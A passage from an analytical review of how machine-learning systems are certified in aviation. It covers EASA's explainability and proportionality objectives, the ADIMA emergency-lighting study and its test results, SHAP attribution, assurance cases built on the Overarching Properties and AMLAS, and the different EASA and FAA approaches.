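People also disagree about which boundary matters most. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, because no civil aviation system today negotiates with pilots and starts tasks on its own. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, sets it lower. It told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. Better definitions of 2A and 2B would not answer this objection, because it applies to much of Level 2.

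### Explanations for engineers and investigators

Luettig and colleagues judged that none of the explainability, human-factors or ethics objectives apply to ADIMA, because the system does not interact with the flight crew and is not meant to provide interactive explanations. They also argue that EASA focuses too heavily on systems that support pilots.

They are right that pilots don't need to know why a network classifies a light as blue, but this only removes the need for operational explainability for the flight crew. In Issue 02, EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every AI level, with the amount depending mainly on criticality. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03 require the applicant to identify who else needs explanations, what they need them for, and which methods would provide them. EXP-04 to EXP-09 cover confidence in the output, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and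 data recording. If the emergency lights failed during an evacuation, investigators would want the voltage curves and the networks' outputs, which no pilot would have seen.

The researchers do not reject the explainability objectives entirely. Their compliance table lists EXP-04 to EXP-09 as covered, and they acknowledge that some objectives appear both there and in their list of inapplicable ones. ADIMA already does much of what those objectives concern, since it checks whether its inputs resemble the training data and logs the lights that fail the check.

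The ethics objectives have the same overlap. The researchers dismiss all of them because there is no crew interaction, yet they list ET-04 and ET-06 as covered in their table. Waller's slides identify these as avoidance of unfair bias and environmental impact, neither of which depends on a crew. The researchers have a much stronger reason to exclude the objective on human attachment, since people are unlikely to become attached to a light detector.

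Their argument is also strongest for most of the human-factors objectives, but those on operational explanations are an exception. EASA includes maintenance engineers among the people who may need such explanations, and ADIMA identifies the lights they should replace. The researchers judge that wrongly reporting a light as broken has a minor effect, while wrongly reporting it as healthy has a major one. A plot of the measured curve beside the expected one might be enough explanation for a technician.

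### What a local explanation can show

Engineers often use feature attribution methods to estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output of a trained model. SHAP, one of the best known, starts from the model's average output, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change each input causes.

Suppose a simplified light classifier uses only two voltages, A and B, and its average confidence that a light is blue is 25%. For one light, knowing only A raises this to 55%, knowing only B raises it to 75%, and knowing both raises it to 95%. If A comes first, A contributes 30 percentage points and B contributes 40. If B comes first, B contributes 50 and A contributes 20. The averages are 25 points for A and 45 for B, which together account for the rise from 25% to 95%.

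Explaining a model's output can expose a bad model. If a landing camera's output depends mainly on a hangar beside the runway, the model is relying on a shortcut that will fail at other airports. But a sensible explanation for one image does not show that the model will handle the next one properly. SHAP also does not determine whether the output is correct. Without the autoencoder's check, ADIMA's classifier labelled motors and empty ports as LEDs, mostly with 100% confidence, and SHAP could divide that confidence among the voltages just as it would for a real LED.

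Luettig and colleagues make a similar point about SHAP and about LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. They say such methods help with understanding and debugging but often provide only local explanations, and do not drive comprehensive testing. They consider global methods, which describe a model's overall behaviour, potentially more useful for certification. However, a global summary can miss what happens in rare conditions, and rankings of the most important inputs can vary with the model's complexity.

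EASA does not treat explanations as a substitute for verification. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite and describes explainability as impractical without confidence in the model's performance. Even so, EXP-02 lists the "absence of unintended behaviours" among the goals that explanations should support. Attribution can reveal an unintended behaviour, but no collection of local explanations can show that there are none, so "support" is best read in a weak sense.

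### Explanations for crews

The case for explanations is much stronger when a pilot has to decide whether to follow an AI's advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots understand the reasoning of a complex model. Without an added layer of explanation, they can only trust the advice or reject it.

A useful explanation for a crew is very different from a SHAP calculation. In one HAIKU example, ISA moves a landing aircraft ahead of a departure and explains that the arrival is faster than expected, so the gap for take-off is now too small. The controller can check this against the traffic. In an emergency, COMBI's users cannot repeat 12 minutes of planning, but they can check the fuel and runway length for three airports. The explanation helps them quickly catch a mistake, even if it omits most of the model's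 internal workings.

EASA's proposed attributes for operational explanations include relevance, timeliness and validity, which can conflict. An explanation short enough to arrive before the decision may omit the factor that made the advice wrong, but a complete one is useless if it arrives afterwards.

HAIKU has tested a cockpit assistant with airline pilots, but not in a way that isolates the value of explanations. Its FOCUS assistant detects when a sudden event such as a lightning strike has startled a single pilot, and highlights the instruments that need attention. In two simulator studies, it helped pilots regain awareness and control quickly. These results are encouraging evidence for directing pilots' attention, but they don't show whether explaining advice helps. To test that, researchers would have to give pilots the same advice with and without explanations. Some of the advice would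 have to be wrong, because a convincing explanation might make pilots more likely to accept bad advice as well as good.

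## The burden on applicants and the assurance-case alternative

EASA intends its framework to require less of applicants when the consequences of failure are less severe. ADIMA is a useful test of this because its cabin version has DAL D and its emergency version DAL A.

### How much easier DAL D is

Luettig and colleagues list 13 entries from EASA's guidance that their work did not cover. Two of the entries seem to be ranges (DA-07 to DA-10 and IMP-02 to IMP-06), which would bring the total to 20 objectives. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because some of these objectives concern plans and validation procedures, which the researchers considered outside the scope of their project. Seven entries also do not apply at DAL D, so the cabin version does not have to meet them.

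Even so, the researchers found little difference between EASA's demands at DAL A and DAL D. By their account, developers must meet most objectives at every level, the requirements for DAL A and B are identical, and B differs from C mainly in requiring more independent checking.

The researchers don't say how many objectives apply at each level, and a count could mislead anyway. The seven objectives that no longer apply at DAL D include some of the hardest in the guidance: the generalisation bound and its verification (LM-04 and LM-14), data verification (DM-08) and the completeness of model verification (LM-16). DAL D therefore reduces the burden on applicants more than the researchers suggest, even if the amount of paperwork hardly changes.

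Applicants also need enough people to meet EASA's expectations for independence. On ADIMA, one person collected the training and validation data, another the test data, and a third the data on temperature and cable length. But the person who collected the test data also did the implementation and the analysis. The researchers acknowledge that their organisation could not provide the independence that EASA expects at DAL A and B. A start-up with a few machine-learning engineers would probably have the same difficulty.

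Tool qualification, which means producing formal evidence that a tool can be trusted, adds more work. A conventional project needs it for only a few tools, but a machine-learning project also uses tools to manage datasets, train models, find outliers, create tests and convert the model for the aircraft. Under DO-330, aviation's standard for tool qualification, a developer can avoid qualifying a tool by verifying its output. That is feasible for ADIMA's export script, which turns the trained weights into C code that the researchers then test. Luettig and colleagues consider manual checking futile for a tool that manages thousands of datasets, and an automatic checker would itself need qualification.

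Finally, any software update after certification triggers recertification, which the researchers say could be slow and costly. ADIMA's networks were trained on LEDs from one manufacturer, and the temperature tests turned up a different type of green LED with a curve like that of a blue one. The classifier misidentified it, and the autoencoder did not flag it. An aircraft manufacturer that changed its LED supplier might therefore have to retrain the networks and seek approval again.

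Recertification does not have to repeat all the original work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis after a change to the development environment or the onboard platform, to determine which objectives the applicant must reassess. Retraining is harder to handle because it can alter every weight in the network, making it unclear how much of the old test evidence would remain valid. Luettig and colleagues want the rules to specify when developers should retrain and how much they must verify afterwards.

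### EASA's reply

In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA says proportionality should be a "cornerstone" of the framework. Issue 02 puts this into practice with a table. For each objective and assurance level, the table shows whether the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, should satisfy it without independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it.

EASA writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that qualification should otherwise match the risk. This guidance concerns AI-based tools that aviation organisations use, but DO-330 follows the same principle. The principle does not help a developer whose tools produce more output than anyone can check. LM-03 is more useful, because an applicant who relies only on tests of the finished model needs little credit for the training environment and so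 has little to qualify.

EASA's other answer is to proceed in phases, starting with less critical systems and revisiting the limits as experience grows. This makes the identical demands at DAL A and B harmless for now, because EASA initially accepts neither level. But it doesn't help DAL D applicants, who are the first to face untested objectives.

### Whether DAL D needs new rules at all

Some researchers think existing standards are already enough at DAL D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, go through DO-178C and related standards objective by objective. Their tables also show strong proportionality, with only nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives applying at Level D.

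Their method moves training out of the software process. The system team trains the network and hands it to the software developers, who write code from it. The trained network takes the place of DO-178C's low-level requirements, the detailed design that programmers implement. Ordinary written requirements at the level above specify what the network must achieve.

Nobody can trace a network's weights to written requirements or show that tests cover everything the weights express. This would block certification at higher levels, but at Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. The developers only have to test the code against the written requirements, which they can do with conventional methods.

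The argument assumes supervised learning and a network that stays frozen in service. It also depends on how the developers label the weights. If they treat the weights as a parameter file, DO-178C requires them to verify all the behaviour the file produces, even at Level D, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network. ADIMA's developers do treat their weights as parameter data, so they would have to relabel them as part of the design to use this argument, although the numbers would be identical.

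The paper shows that DO-178C does not examine the weak points of machine learning at Level D, but not that those weak points are harmless. Leaving them unexamined may be acceptable where a failure has only minor effects, since conventional Level D software also gets little scrutiny. EASA still has to explain what safety benefit its additional DAL D objectives provide.

### Comments and costs

The companies that will have to comply have presumably told EASA what they think, but no industry comments on NPA 2025-07 or proposed Issue 03 appear to be public, and neither do any figures for the cost of compliance. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment in its terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In its summary of the NPA, it says it expects benefits for innovation and efficiency but does not quantify them.

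Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that costs would rise dramatically if European and American rules diverged and systems had to be certified twice, but they give no figures and work for companies that would pay those costs. The ANITI researchers' complaint about prohibitive computing requirements is more independent, but it is based on one small network. The available evidence therefore shows which objectives are difficult, but not whether meeting them is too expensive.

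### Arguing for three properties

The alternative to a fixed list of objectives is an assurance case, in which the applicant argues, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The Overarching Properties supply the three main claims of such a case. They came out of work sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and involving both industry and government. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set them out formally, and in plainer words they are:

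- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, given what its stakeholders need and what safety requires.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

In an assurance case, the applicant breaks each claim into smaller ones until a test result, analysis or document can support each of them directly. The applicant and the authority also have to agree on what the objectives should be, whereas with a conventional standard they negotiate only how to meet them.

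Luettig and colleagues built an argument of this kind for ADIMA's emergency lighting version. One branch under Intent concerns generalisation and holds that the written description is complete only if it includes adequate requirements for data not used to train the networks. Three claims support this: the autoencoder catches unsuitable devices, monitoring detects changes in the data, and the developers have identified the relevant kinds of unseen data.

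The test results show why the design needs the autoencoder. The classifier made no errors on its training and validation data, but correctly identified only 83.3% of artificially aged LEDs. It was wrong about every motor and empty socket, usually with full confidence, so its output gave no warning. The researchers tried three other ways to catch such inputs, including an extra "garbage" class, but none was reliable.

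The classifier's perfect score deserves little weight. The researchers trained it until it reached 100% on the validation data, so the score reflects their stopping rule. They also split 1,600 curves at random between training and validation. The curves came from only 80 LEDs, each measured 20 times, so curves from the same LED almost certainly ended up in both sets.

The autoencoder correctly rejected the motors and empty sockets, but labelled 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. The researchers accept the first error because manufacturing differences may also shorten a new LED's life, and the second because an aged LED still gives light. However, their own system requirement allows less than 1% false negatives when predicting an LED's health. If labelling an aged LED as new counts as a false negative, the system far exceeds that limit.

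The published argument does not resolve this. Its claim about the autoencoder specifies "a false negative rate of x" but never gives x a value, and the table of evidence has only a dash beside the claim about monitoring. No authority should approve an emergency lighting system on that basis, but the argument makes it easy to see what is missing.

### The doubts that remained

The researchers mark several defeaters, meaning doubts that undermine a claim until someone answers them:

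- Nobody can show that the ODD is complete, even after a thorough analysis of what affects the voltage curves.
- Rare combinations of conditions are hard to define and hard to find data for, so the data may not represent the ODD.
- No guidance says which other devices someone might connect, so the developers may have missed some.
- It is unclear which training parameters and analyses a reviewer needs to see to judge the model's requirements.
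- There is no accepted measure of when testing is sufficient.
- The developers may not have thought of every source of unintended behaviour.

The green LED that looked blue illustrates the problem with unlisted devices. It was outside the ODD, but its curve fell within the range the autoencoder had learnt to accept.

Most of these gaps also appear among the EASA objectives that ADIMA did not meet, such as DM-08 and LM-16. Changing the form of the case did not produce the missing evidence. For example, under the argument, ADIMA must identify lights with at most about one error in a million. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent, error-free samples, and the researchers had 80 LEDs.

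The argument adds a link between each gap and the safety claim that depends on it, so a reviewer can consider whether something else in the design compensates. For ADIMA, the researchers suggest a safe mode in which the emergency lights come on if the controlling module stops sending commands. That would help if the module failed, but not if the system had assigned the emergency function to a motor.

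### Cases for other systems

*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three publicly available aviation applications. The arguments shared some features, but their strategies differed with the technology. According to Daw and Holloway, the case for a camera-based landing system relied on data quality, performance metrics and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The case for a collision-avoidance network combined formal verification with a safety net in operation, since the network imitates a table that engineers have already validated. The case for an engine monitor relied partly on evidence about transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained for another task.

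Nobody has such a table for runway images, which is a good reason to let applicants choose their evidence. Varchev and colleagues also expect authorities to learn good practice by comparing proposals from different applicants.

Daw and Holloway report that the developers of a battery monitor could establish Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway reasonably present this as proof that the method can diagnose problems. But the monitor was DAL D, a level at which Dmitriev and colleagues argue that conventional standards would suffice. An assurance case can therefore be a heavier burden than a checklist, even for a system of low criticality.

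The literature also comes from a small group of people. Daw is an author of the ADIMA study, the three-application study and the defence of the Overarching Properties, which Holloway helped develop. This does not make their work wrong, but there are few independent trials on machine learning.

The University of York's AMLAS method gives applicants more structure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with an argument template that the developer fills in for the particular system.

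The worked example is a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. Engineers work out how much fog the detector can tolerate and still meet its safety requirement. If normal operation never involves that much fog, the result supports the claim that the detector is robust. The developer must also justify the test data and show that the people who verified the model were independent of those who built it.

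The stages resemble EASA's W-shaped process, so an applicant could probably reuse much of the work. Hawkins, one of the method's developers, has worked with others to apply AMLAS in full to a wildfire alert system, where the case centred on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Paterson and colleagues still describe their evaluation as under way and list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. A template can prompt a developer to claim that the test data are sufficient, but a reviewer cannot determine from it how much data is enough.

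### Whether an authority would accept the argument

The main disadvantage for an applicant is uncertainty. Luettig and colleagues warn that proposing a novel means of compliance carries significant risk because the authority may reject it. A company could spend years collecting evidence for an argument that fails, whereas with a published objective it would at least know what to work on.

An assurance case also relies heavily on the reviewer's judgment. The group that developed the Overarching Properties tried to write criteria for deciding whether a system has them. According to Daw and Holloway, case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, and the group published the properties without the criteria. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same argument, and a persuasive applicant might get a weak case approved.

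EASA's objectives reduce this problem but don't remove it. DM-08 requires an applicant to confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate, but someone still has to judge what "appropriate" means. Every applicant at least has to address the question, whereas a developer writing an assurance case might never raise it.

The two approaches could work together, with EASA's objectives supplying evidence inside an assurance case. The ODD parameters (DA-03) and data verification (DM-08) would support Intent. Performance on the test set (LM-09) would support Correctness, and robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) and input monitoring (EXP-05) could support Innocuity. Daw and Holloway reject a checklist approach to the Overarching Properties because it treats completed items as sufficient. They would still expect an argument for why the evidence is enough.

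This would be particularly useful for LM-04. In the scheme that Daw and Holloway describe, the required degree of generalisation belongs under Intent, the tests of it under Correctness, and safety beyond the tested inputs under Innocuity. A loose bound would then be weak evidence for one claim, and other evidence might strengthen that claim. Under a fixed objective, the applicant either supplies an acceptable bound or fails to meet the objective. EASA would have to permit such trade-offs explicitly, or applicants would end up preparing both the full list of objectives and the assurance case.

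### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as standards-first and the FAA's as applications-first. EASA writes general guidance before approving systems. The FAA takes individual projects through its existing process, settles new questions in documents called issue papers, and plans to develop broader standards from that experience.

The paper's main example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a slower algorithm, and the function has DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA test results, a description of the network and its ODD, and an account of the training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The paper describing this example has three authors, one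 of whom works for Collins, so it is partly the company's account of its own success.

The case only partly supports Dmitriev and colleagues. The FAA needed no new regulation, but it wanted evidence about data and training that DO-178C does not require. The case also does not show that the applications-first route works for anything harder than optional advice.

The approaches differ less in practice than in name. EASA has been applying its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA is also less free to wait for experience, because the EU's AI Act requires it to make rules.

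A joint industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), could bring the two together. Its first release, due in mid-2026 according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, covers only DAL C and D. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA had a more basic objection, that the draft focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model that ends up on the aircraft.

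The FAA has described characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements for the finished model, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. An applicant who finds EASA's objectives LM-04 and DM-08 too difficult would face much the same questions in the United States, but with more room to negotiate how to answer them.
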